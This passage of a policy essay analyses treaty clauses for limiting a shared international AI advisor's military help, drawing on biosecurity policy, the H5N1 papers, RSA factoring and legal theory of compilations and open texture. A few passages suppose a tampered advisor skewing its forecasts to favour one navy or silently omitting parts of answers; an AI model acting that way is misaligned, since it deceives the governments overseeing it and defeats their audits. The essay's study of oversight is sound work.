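The weakest premise is that the rule exists to stop any shift in the military balance. Governments do not hold ordinary peaceful cooperation to this standard. They trade with rivals, train rivals' students and share medical research, knowing that this makes those rivals stronger. Even during the Cold War, Western European governments let their companies supply the Soviet gas pipeline.

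The members of a shared advisor could choose a narrower aim, such as only keeping it from helping anyone design nuclear or biological weapons, or only keeping generals from using it to run a war. The advisor could then answer Q3 without defeating the purpose of the rule. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that such a rule would not address the most important military effects of the advice. But that would not make the rule a failure, because its makers never meant it to stop those effects.

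They could also aim to prevent only sudden or secret shifts. If a rival's economy grows by an extra 10% over several years, other governments can read the statistics, see new shipyards on satellite photographs and respond with arms or alliances. They would get no such warning if the rival suddenly learned to read their encrypted messages. This aim would justify allowing Q3 and withholding Q5, even though Q5 is pure mathematics and Q3 might add more to the rival's armed strength in the end. The aim is reasonable, but a rule based on it would separate slow, visible effects from fast, hidden ones, so it would allow some civilian questions and withhold others.

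## Judging a question by the consequences of its answer

If the members mainly wanted to prevent large shifts in military power, or only sudden or secret ones, they could write that aim into the rule. Under a consequence rule, the advisor would refuse a question if the answer would probably strengthen the asker's armed forces by more than a set amount, whether a navy or a transport ministry had asked and whether or not the question mentioned a weapon. The rule could stop a university from getting a faster way to factor large numbers (Q5) but let an army ask how to repair a canteen roof.

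### A formula with four choices

Let M(t) be the asker's military capability t years after it asks. The difference that the answer makes is then:

D(t) = E[M(t) | answer] − E[M(t) | no answer]

E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The advisor refuses if D(t) exceeds a threshold θ at any time within T years. Before applying this rule, the members have to choose a measure (M), a baseline (what happens with no answer), a period (T) and the threshold (θ).

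The measure closest to what governments care about is probably the chance of winning a war against a particular rival. But general staffs keep their estimates of this chance secret, and two rivals would be unlikely to agree on one. They could agree more easily on the number of warships, but counting warships would miss any gain in codebreaking. They would also have to decide whether to measure a country's own strength or its strength relative to other countries.

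The baseline includes the work that the asker's engineers and foreign companies would do without the advisor. Somebody has to estimate what they would have discovered, and when.

A threshold of zero would forbid nearly everything, since almost any gain in wealth helps an army a little. A percentage threshold would treat members unequally, because 1% of the largest member's forces may be more than 20% of the smallest's. The formula also leaves out an answer's benefits. A vaccination plan (Q6) that saved a million lives would fail the test if it raised the army's strength by slightly more than θ. The members could add a term for benefits, but they would then have to measure and forecast those too.

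### One battery, several verdicts

Suppose the answer to Q2 is a battery that stores 50% more energy, and the members measure the average time the asker's submarines can stay underwater, with a threshold of 10%. The navy has 20 boats and can refit one a year, starting at once. Each refitted boat gains 50%, so after t years the fleet's average has risen by 50% × t/20, or 2.5 percentage points a year.

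If the period is two years, the gain is 5% and the advisor answers. If it is twenty years, the gain reaches 50% and the advisor refuses.

Now suppose a company in a rival country would have put the same battery on sale three years later. Without the advisor, the navy would start its refits in year three and stay three boats behind. Three boats out of 20 are worth 7.5%, so the advisor can answer even under the twenty-year rule. If the company had needed five years, the difference would be five boats, or 12.5%, and the advisor would have to refuse.

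| Period | Nobody else would find it | On sale in 3 years anyway | On sale in 5 years anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5%: answer | 5%: answer | 5%: answer |
| 20 years | 50%: refuse | 7.5%: answer | 12.5%: refuse |

The members can set the period by treaty, but the verdict on Q2 would also depend on whether a foreign laboratory is three years or five from a discovery. Nobody can check that when the ministry asks, and even the laboratory's own managers may not know.

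The baseline also makes the rule stricter when an international project succeeds in its other aims. If the members had the only advanced AI, few outsiders would find its answers soon, so D would be large and the advisor would refuse more questions. The rule would permit nearly everything if several countries had similar systems, because others would soon find nearly every answer without the advisor.

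### Expected results in American biology

The closest existing practice is the oversight of dual-use research in biology. In 2012 the US government adopted a policy on research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to threaten, among other things, public health, agriculture or national security. It covered only 15 germs and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, so officials had to forecast consequences only for work on those lists.

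A new policy in May 2024 covered many more germs and added a stricter category for work that might create a dangerous pandemic germ. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful in certain ways, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The White House approved the replacement more than 14 months later, on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

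The United States Government (2026) describes its new policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The policy covers any germ or biological toxin. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist a vaccine, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". If one of the seven outcomes is only possible, an independent body must review the research first.

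An experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will occur, but an outcome that is possible but highly unlikely does not count. The 2024 policy used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" instead and explained it in nearly the same words, so the standard of likelihood has not changed.

This policy's measure is looser than the formula's and covers health, farming, the economy, national security and the environment. The policy sets its threshold at "significant" and gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. It doesn't specify a time period or a baseline for comparison, so a scientist can't tell whether it matters that a foreign laboratory will publish the same result next year.

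SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording could complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's 2026 report. The same report says 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would hinder the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

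Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

The policy generally does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use software to design new germs, but it applies once they propose to make one. American officials can wait for the laboratory stage because a design does nothing until someone builds it. A shared advisor's board would have to act before releasing the design, because it could not control every member's laboratories.

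### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person.

The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the results. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government announced the recommendation in December 2011.

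The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarification. Both papers appeared within three months.

The board had some good reasons to change its mind. Fouchier explained that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, which made it seem less dangerous than the board had believed. Members also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in wild strains. Nobody had found a practical way to send the details only to scientists who needed them. But Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce a yes vote.

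The reversal shows how sensitive such forecasts are to new information. An advisory board can reasonably revise its forecasts, but the need to do so is awkward for a board that can't take back an answer. The 12–6 vote is more worrying for a consequence rule. Eighteen people from the same country had read the same paper and heard the same briefings, and a third still disagreed with the majority. Officials from rival states would probably disagree more.

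Surveys give indirect evidence that experts would disagree about the consequences of an answer. In *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked specialists how likely a large biological attack was within ten years, and the estimates covered almost the whole range of probabilities. But that question was about attackers, and specialists might agree more about a particular experiment. A direct test would give the same proposals to separate panels in rival countries and compare their verdicts.

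### Harm from a fact about whole numbers

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. Information is an "enemy hazard" if it makes an adversary stronger, so a consequence rule is roughly a ban on large enemy hazards. Bostrom also classifies hazards by form. A data hazard is specific data that is dangerous, such as a germ's genetic sequence. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Pointing out which of many public facts is the dangerous one creates an attention hazard. In these terms, the biosecurity board first tried to release the idea of an airborne H5N1 and hold back the data.

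Q5 shows that a data hazard may not look like one. Many websites have used RSA, an encryption method in which a user picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product. If the primes are 53 and 61, the product is 3,233. The user also publishes a second number, say 17. To read a message, she needs a secret number, 2,753, which works because 17 × 2,753 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 52 × 60. Anyone who can split 3,233 into 53 and 61 can also work out 2,753. The products in ordinary RSA keys today have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to split those on an ordinary computer in a useful time. A mathematician could ask Q5 and receive a full proof, and neither the question nor the proof would mention a secret.

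In 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, 16 days after the previous record (Ivezic (2026), *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made 1,024-bit keys cheaper to attack (Kovacs (2026), *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits remained safe from both methods. The military value of either result therefore depends on which rivals still use short keys, which a board could not learn from the mathematics.

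On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported more serious results in a joint statement with OpenAI, which said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld their methods and even the exact dates of discovery.

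Anthropic had treated a similar result differently in July. It published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method, with full technical details and code (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*). HAWK was then a candidate in a competition for new standards, so publishing the attack helped the judges and exposed few users. The greatest strength of a consequence rule is that it could treat the two discoveries differently, which a rule that listed "attacks on encryption" would not.

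The December case also shows how hard it is to choose the baseline and the period. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third might too, and the companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". If so, withholding the methods gains time but not lasting safety.

The American National Security Agency warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). A codebreaker who gets the answer to Q5 in 2030 could read messages from 2026, even if everyone has changed their encryption by then. A two-year period would include some of this damage, but it might miss the damage from a secret that becomes useful only in a later war.

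Releasing only the idea had effects too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was and that Bitcoin plunged. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Outsiders who had not seen the methods could hardly have judged that for themselves.

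### Training a model to judge its own answer

Companies already train AI models to consider the possible consequences of an answer. Under the older method, models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. o3 provided the details of an electrical circuit for igniting a material common in fireworks, but refused when a second prompt requested the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

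OpenAI trained its GPT-5 model with "safe-completions" instead. During training, another model scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

A detailed recipe for a weapon might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can. A later paper, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps a model's threshold for refusing but steers its refusals towards explanations and alternatives.

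Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's answers to dual-use prompts were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so a smaller experiment that changed only the safety training is better evidence. In that experiment, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts. On biological prompts, it was as safe as the old method and produced more helpful answers.

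OpenAI's threshold for help with wrongdoing is "meaningful facilitation," which means that an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. This is a modest kind of consequence rule, because the grader can find most of what it needs in the text, such as quantities and step-by-step instructions. Intent still matters, since the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building.

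A board could use the same training to keep dangerous details out of the answer to Q6. The training would help little with Q2, because a battery's military effect depends on shipyards and rivals that the text doesn't describe.

### When only the advisor can make the forecast

To apply the full formula, someone has to predict how a new answer will affect a country's armed forces over years. If the advisor is better than human experts in most fields, it may be the only one able to make that prediction. The members would then depend on the advisor to limit itself.

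Suppose the advisor favoured one navy, perhaps because engineers in the host country had tampered with it. In the submarine example, it would only have to say that the foreign company was three years from developing the same battery instead of five. That would lower the gain from 12.5% to 7.5%, and the question would be answered instead of refused. The estimate would be hard to disprove later, because the company might abandon its research once the battery was on the market.

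An honest advisor could also reach the wrong verdict by mistake, especially when D is near the threshold. If its forecasts of D had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it would wrongly refuse a battery whose true D is 7.5% about 31% of the time.

In American biology, too, scientists must first judge whether their own projects are dangerous. But the independent review body may audit up to 25% of the cases each year in which they reported no danger, and its members understand the science about as well as the applicants do. For a superhuman advisor, the auditors might have to be other AI systems built by separate teams. If three such systems agreed, that would be some reason for confidence, though less if all three had learned from the same data.

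The members could also score old forecasts against events, but they would never see what would have happened without each answer. To estimate that, they could delay some borderline answers by a year at random and compare the results with those for answers released at once, as in a drug trial. This might work for short-term effects, but governments would have to accept random delays to answers they wanted.

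### Forecasts as military advice

Even an honest and accurate forecast creates a second problem. Suppose a transport ministry submits 1,000 questions about materials, engines and software, and the advisor reports how much each answer would strengthen the army. The ministry could then rank civilian research by military value. A general could have his own scientists work through that list from the top, even if the advisor answered none of the questions. The rule itself would therefore create an attention hazard. If the board saw the forecasts, its members from rival states would also learn which research has the most military value.

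One remedy is a sealed forecast, in which the advisor works out D in secret and tells officials only whether the question is permitted. If it is, the advisor answers as usual. This hides much of the ranking, but the ministry can still infer from a refusal that the answer is worth more than θ to its army.

A patient ministry can learn more by varying the question. It could ask for a battery with one energy density, then a higher one, and note where the refusals begin. Each reply can halve the remaining range, so ten questions are enough to find that point among 1,024 levels.

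The members could limit the number of questions, or have the advisor refuse some harmless ones at random. If 2% of civilian questions exceed the threshold and the advisor also refuses 8% of the rest, it would refuse about 10% of questions, and only a fifth of those would be dangerous. The members would lose nearly 8% of their answers just to disguise the other refusals. The advisor would also have to give the same verdict whenever a ministry repeated or reworded a question, because otherwise the ministry could work out which refusals were random by asking a few more times.

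The advisor could also leave out the dangerous part of an answer without saying so. The ministry would then get no refusal to learn from. But the advisor would be misleading the governments that own it, and they would have more reason to doubt everything else it told them.

Sealing also makes the advisor's honesty harder to check, since the members can't examine numbers they never see. They could store the forecasts under joint lock and open them at the end of the period, when much of their military value would be gone. But if the period were twenty years, the advisor would have been answering questions for that long before anyone could check its first full forecast.

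## Single questions and series of questions

A board that applies rules on purpose, content, askers or consequences judges one question at a time. It could apply any of these rules without a mistake and still help a member complete a military project, because the project may need several answers that each look harmless. Suppose three civilian bodies in one country consult the shared advisor in the same year.

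| Who asks | What they ask | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Fisheries ministry | Which steel and paint last longest in sea ice | Trawlers |
| Transport ministry | The safest winter route through an icy strait | Cargo ships |
| Weather service | How to predict calm spells a week ahead | Forecasts for islanders |

The navy could combine the answers to keep a garrison on a remote northern island supplied all winter, which no single answer would let it do. A purpose rule would allow all three questions because the askers are sincere, an asker rule because they are civilians, and a list rule because nobody would think to list paint as a weapons subject. The navy need not have planned this, because it could come across the answers later in government files.

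### When a set is military and its members are not

A pile of bricks can weigh more than a tonne although no brick in it does. "Military" may be a property of this kind, which a set of answers has and none of the answers has. To put this precisely, let S be the set of answers a member has received, and let f(S) be the chance that a particular military project succeeds with their help. With no answers, the chance is f(∅). A board that judges answers singly, as it might with the consequence formula, approves an answer a if:

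f({a}) − f(∅) ≤ θ

Here θ is the largest increase in f the members will tolerate. Every answer in S can pass this test even when the total increase, f(S) − f(∅), is far above θ.

Suppose the supply project depends on solving three separate problems, and the navy's own staff have a 20% chance of solving each. Their chance of solving all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. That chance rises to 4% if the advisor solves one problem, 20% if it solves two, and 100% if it solves all three. If θ is 10 percentage points, each answer passes when the board judges it alone, because it adds only 3.2 points, but the three answers together add 99.2 points.

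A board that remembered earlier answers would do 16 points better, because it would allow the first answer and refuse the next. But its verdict on the weather question would then depend on whether another ministry had already asked about the strait, so an official could no longer classify the question just by reading it.

Remembering earlier answers is not enough when many small effects add up. If 50 answers each raise the chance of success by one percentage point, none of them exceeds the threshold on its own. To catch this, the board would have to compare the total increase with the threshold, not just the increase from the newest answer.

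Researchers who study AI models have found the same difficulty with safeguards that judge each request alone.

### Secret collections of unclassified facts

American officials have faced this problem for decades, because a foreign intelligence service can collect facts that the government released separately. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items don't, and if that connection itself meets the ordinary standards for secrecy. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees classification, still relied on the order in August 2026.

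Some specialists reject classification by compilation. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, defends the "keystone principle", which holds that if the whole is secret, at least one of its parts must be secret too, because otherwise an adversary can collect and assemble the parts. On this view, merely arranging unclassified facts cannot create a secret. If a secret does emerge, officials were probably wrong to leave all the parts unclassified. The chapter treats a compilation differently if the compiler has added expert judgement, for example by picking out the reliable facts.

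The members of a shared advisor could apply the keystone principle by refusing one essential part of each project they feared. The board would then need no record of earlier questions, because a member could not get the missing part by asking through another ministry. But the members would have to foresee the project to choose the part, and the part would have to be one civilians could do without. In the example, refusing all questions about the strait would hinder the navy but also leave cargo ships without a safe route.

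### The mosaic argument in court

American agencies make a similar argument when they withhold records requested under the Freedom of Information Act. They compare harmless details to mosaic tiles, which form a picture only when put together. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about MKULTRA, the CIA's secret research on brainwashing and related techniques.

The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and their institutions. The court held that the agency could withhold even the institutions, because an observer who knew about the project could often use them to identify the researchers. It quoted an earlier ruling that a piece of data may help "even when the individual piece is not of obvious importance in itself". It also said that judges should defer to the agency's director, who, unlike them, knew "the whole picture".

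Few people deny that harmless facts can combine into a revealing one. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls this uncontroversial as a description of the world but notes that people usually use it as an argument. David Pozen, then a law student, wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005 that the theory was essentially valid, but objected that agencies applied it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse. Because almost any detail might complete someone's mosaic, an agency that relies on that possibility can withhold almost anything.

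Pozen's objection would be stronger on an international board. American judges defer to the CIA's director because they assume he is protecting their own country. If a member claimed that a rival's question about steel, combined with its other questions, served a hidden military purpose, the rival would see no reason to defer and could not prove the claim false.

### Bomb designs from open sources

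In 1979 the American government argued that an article could be secret even if its sources were public. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department asked the editors to leave out some technical parts, and the government sued when they refused.

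According to Judge Warren's (1979) summary in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the government claimed a right to censor information from the public domain if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The defendants replied that any diligent person could find the same facts.

Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed parts. He acknowledged that some of the information was already public, but gave weight to the writer's skill in recognising which facts mattered and asking the right questions. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, although it might let a medium-sized country move faster. However, the ruling is not a pure test of the set argument, because the article also contained concepts that Warren could not find in public sources.

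The injunction kept the information secret only briefly. Other newspapers published it, the government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

The Nth Country Experiment had tested more directly what people could assemble from public facts. From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, had a few young physicists try to design a bomb without access to secrets (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019)). The "Nth country" was the unknown next country that might build a bomb.

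David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. All three had recently finished their doctorates. The National Security Archive (2025) explains that they could use open literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. After three years they had a design, and a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory told them it would have worked.

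The same designer doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory had chosen these three from the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists who built the first ones. They produced only a design, and a country would still have needed the nuclear material and engineers with practical skills that are hard to learn by reading.

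American law treated the physicists' work largely in line with the set argument. They needed security clearances because any design they produced would be secret from the moment they created it, even though their sources were public. The Energy Department still withholds the list of open publications they used, although export rules exempt published information and would let a foreigner read each one.

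Nuclear material is a natural keystone, because inspectors can guard it even if someone works out a design. A project that needs only knowledge, such as a new method of codebreaking, has no physical part to guard, so the members would have to find the keystone among the advisor's answers.

### Reviewing a member's whole record

Under cumulative review, the board would judge each new question together with everything the same member had already asked. The board would need a record of questions from every ministry, and from the universities and companies through which a government could ask them.

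*Classification of Compilations of Information* describes a case, *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, that raised the need to remember what different people have asked for. A reporter had requested the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units in the US Army. Under the army's own regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. A district court ordered the army to release all the ratings, noting that different people could have requested them one by one. The army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt at a very early stage, and in 1982 an appeals court reversed the order.

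A board with a complete log would notice such requests from one country more easily than the army would. But it could not tell whether two allied members were sharing their answers. If it treated allies as a single asker, the members would first have to agree on which countries were allied, and a small country could be refused an answer because of its partner's questions.

The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. A member with 1,000 answers could combine them into 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Human reviewers could not check this many, so the advisor or another AI would have to. The members would then depend on forecasts they had little means of checking, as they would under a consequence rule.

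The members would also need a rule for deciding when a set of answers reveals too much. The chapter on compilations includes a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. This leaves open whether 23 locations, or 499, would be classified. The members could settle that case by choosing a number, because one silo is much like another, but answers about paint, sea routes and weather have no common unit to count.

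The chapter proposes a unit for measuring the damage that an item's release would cause. A Confidential item counts as one point and a Secret item as 100, so a collection of 100 different Confidential items would need Secret protection. But a person cleared only for Confidential items could cross that limit by reading two permitted reports, one with 60 items and one with 50. According to the chapter, the scheme is sound in theory but unlikely to work in general use.

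A further difficulty is how long old answers should count towards the limit. If they count for ever, a country that consults the advisor often will eventually reach it through ordinary civilian use. If they stop counting after five years, a government can wait and then combine the old answers, which will probably still be useful, with new ones.

### Suspicion and exposure

Even with a workable limit, cumulative review would make large civilian programmes look suspicious. A polar research station needs strong materials, safe routes and good forecasts for the same reasons as a garrison. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programmes serve a hidden military project, and reviewers flag nine of them but also 5% of the other 990. They would flag about 59 programmes, about 50 of them wrongly. Each wrongly flagged programme might lose answers it needed, or have to wait while its government explained questions asked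 by ministries the programme had never dealt with.

Reviewers would also learn each member's plans, and some of them would work for that member's rivals. In *Sims*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that an intelligence agency's inquiries can be valuable to adversaries, even something like a subscription to an obscure technical journal. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), a district court let the government withhold a chronological list of its policy studies, including the unclassified titles. Officials had argued that the list would show foreign analysts which issues worried the United States and how it reacted to events. A complete record of a government's questions to a superhuman advisor would reveal far more than such a list.

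American judges have also applied the mosaic idea to government surveillance. According to *New Law Review Article*, the court in the *Maynard* case found that government actions that are not searches individually may become a search when combined. By the same reasoning, members willing to show the board one question might refuse to show it ten years of questions.

An AI could review the records and give the board only its verdicts, which would protect most of the members' plans. But a ministry whose question was harmless by itself would want to know why the advisor had refused it, and could not contest a mistake without an explanation. The explanation would have to identify the other answers involved and the project they might serve, so it could show a government how to combine what it already had. The court in *Sims* saw a similar risk, remarking that explaining why information must stay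 secret can itself convey something valuable.

The members could reduce these burdens by reviewing records only for a few named projects, such as building a nuclear weapon. The reviewers would know which combinations to look for, and most civilian programmes would not come close to matching them. A review for military projects in general has no such limit, because a large country's answers about steel, shipping, medicine and growth will almost certainly together be useful to its armed forces.

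## Five possible wordings tested on the same questions

A treaty needs exact wording, and that wording depends on the kind of rule it uses. The first four clauses below each rely on one kind of rule. The fifth, the core clause, forbids only weapons work and plans against other members, and leaves doubtful cases to a standing body of the members' representatives.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| List | The advisor shall not answer questions about the weapons and military systems named in the annex. |
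| Purpose | Members shall not ask questions intended to further any military purpose. |
| Asker | The advisor shall not answer armed forces or anyone acting for them. |
| Consequence | The advisor shall not give an answer expected to raise the asking member's military capability by more than 5% within ten years. |
| Core | The advisor shall not help anyone design, produce or operate weapons, or plan action against another member. It may answer all other questions. A standing body shall rule on doubtful cases before the advisor answers. |

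Suppose that the annex to the list clause names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, warships, combat aircraft and ammunition.

None of the five wordings sets a numerical limit, although rivals can agree on a number more easily than on a word. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use numerical limits in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would stop states from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words.

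Scher and colleagues' cap on training computation makes sense because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A cap on the computation used for each answer would limit answers about vaccines as much as answers about warheads. Even for training, a cap is not enough, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Scher and colleagues therefore also ban some research, which they have to describe in words.

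### The verdicts

In the table, Q1 is assumed to come from the laboratory that designs a country's warheads, and the other questions from a civilian ministry or a university.

| | List | Purpose | Asker | Consequence | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: a better warhead | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse if the gain exceeds 5% | Refuse |
| Q2: a better battery | Answer | Depends on the intention | Depends on whether the navy is behind it | Depends on the forecast | Answer |
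| Q3: faster national growth | Answer | Answer, unless the aim is to pay for arms | Answer | Refuse if the growth would be large | Answer |
| Q4: another member's lowest offer | Answer | Answer, unless the talks concern arms or bases | Answer | Usually answer | Doubtful |
| Q5: faster factoring | Answer | Depends on the intention | Depends on whether codebreakers are behind it | Probably refuse | Doubtful |
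| Q6: rapid vaccination | Answer | Answer | Answer | Probably answer | Answer |

The consequence clause could permit Q1, the question that every civilian-only rule has to block, because a state with thousands of warheads might gain less than 5% from a slightly better warhead.

Under the core clause, Q4 is doubtful because learning a member's negotiating limit might count as planning action against that member. Q5 is doubtful because a factoring method is not obviously a weapon, but a program that uses it to read a rival's messages might be. If a navy asked Q2 because it wanted the battery for an attack submarine, the body would have to decide whether the battery was part of a weapon. The core clause is not strictly a civilian-only rule, because it also permits some plainly military questions, such as how to feed a garrison.

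### Grading the clauses

Whether a clause fits its aim depends on what the aim is, so the next table grades fit twice.

| Clause | Clear verdicts | Agreement between rivals | Checkable when asked | Fit, if the aim is no direct help with weapons | Fit, if the aim is a stable military balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Good | Good, once they agree on the list | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Purpose | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
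| Asker | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Consequence | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good on paper |
| Core | Good for weapons, poor at the edges | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |

An official can apply the list clause by comparing a question with the annex. But the clause misses weapons the drafters did not foresee, and it blocks harmless questions about listed weapons. A town that found old shells in a field could not ask how to dispose of them, because the annex names ammunition. The core clause would allow that question, since disposal is not design, production or operation.

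The purpose clause covers weapons that nobody has invented yet. But whether it allows a question depends on what a ministry intends to do with the answer. The other members cannot see that intention, and they would judge it differently for a friend than for a rival.

The words "anyone acting for them" extend the asker clause to civilian laboratories that design warheads for the armed forces. They also make the clause hard to check, because the board would have to find out whether a navy had prompted the transport ministry to ask Q2. The clause still would not cover a ministry that asks for its own reasons and later passes the answer to the armed forces.

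Only the consequence clause directly addresses the military balance. It does badly on the first three tests because deciding any hard case requires a forecast that perhaps only the advisor could make.

Most violations of the core clause would be visible in the question or the draft answer. A member could still disguise a question about a bomb as one about metal shells under pressure, or ask for a weapon design in pieces. The board could look for the pieces by checking members' past questions for signs of a few named weapons projects.

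### Can a rule have doubtful cases?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that all general rules have doubtful cases, a feature he called "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Such doubts come partly from language and partly from lawmakers' inability to foresee every case. If lawmakers never considered electric toy cars, for example, they have not decided whether quiet in the park matters more than children's pleasure. So a hard question such as Q5 does not by itself show that a clause is undefined.

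Hart also explained why some rules produce few doubtful cases. A legislature can forbid killing with a few exceptions, such as self-defence, because few other circumstances change how people regard a killing. It cannot list every careless act, so it requires "reasonable care" and lets courts weigh the details. Designing a warhead is like killing in this respect, because few facts about the asker would make its rivals want the advisor to help. Designing a battery is more like carelessness, because too much depends on the circumstances. This is a good reason to forbid weapons work outright and leave batteries out of the ban.

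But Hart's plain cases depend on "general agreement in judgments" about whether a word applies. Rival governments probably agree about what a warhead is, but they have never agreed about what counts as a military purpose, as the long dispute over peaceful uses of space showed. Open texture is therefore a better defence of the core clause than of the purpose clause.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that words alone could settle even the plain cases. He asked whether a rule against vehicles in the park would stop local patriots from putting a working Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller to mean that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

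A similar case could arise under the core clause if a state asked how to stop its warheads from going off in a fire. The answer would help it design a weapon but also make every member safer. The members could write in an exception for safety or refuse the question anyway. Schauer sees the debate between Hart and Fuller as partly about how formal a legal system should be. Rivals have good reason to be very formal, because with such an exception, states would soon describe every improvement to a warhead as a safety measure.

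### Precise rules and broad standards

The members would still have to decide how much to settle in advance. Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards* that precise rules usually take more work to write, while broad standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

Suppose that negotiating a precise entry on batteries takes officials 5,000 hours, and that checking a question against it takes six minutes. A broad standard takes 500 hours to negotiate, but each question then takes five hours of argument. For n questions, the two cost the same when:

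5,000 + 0.1n = 500 + 5n

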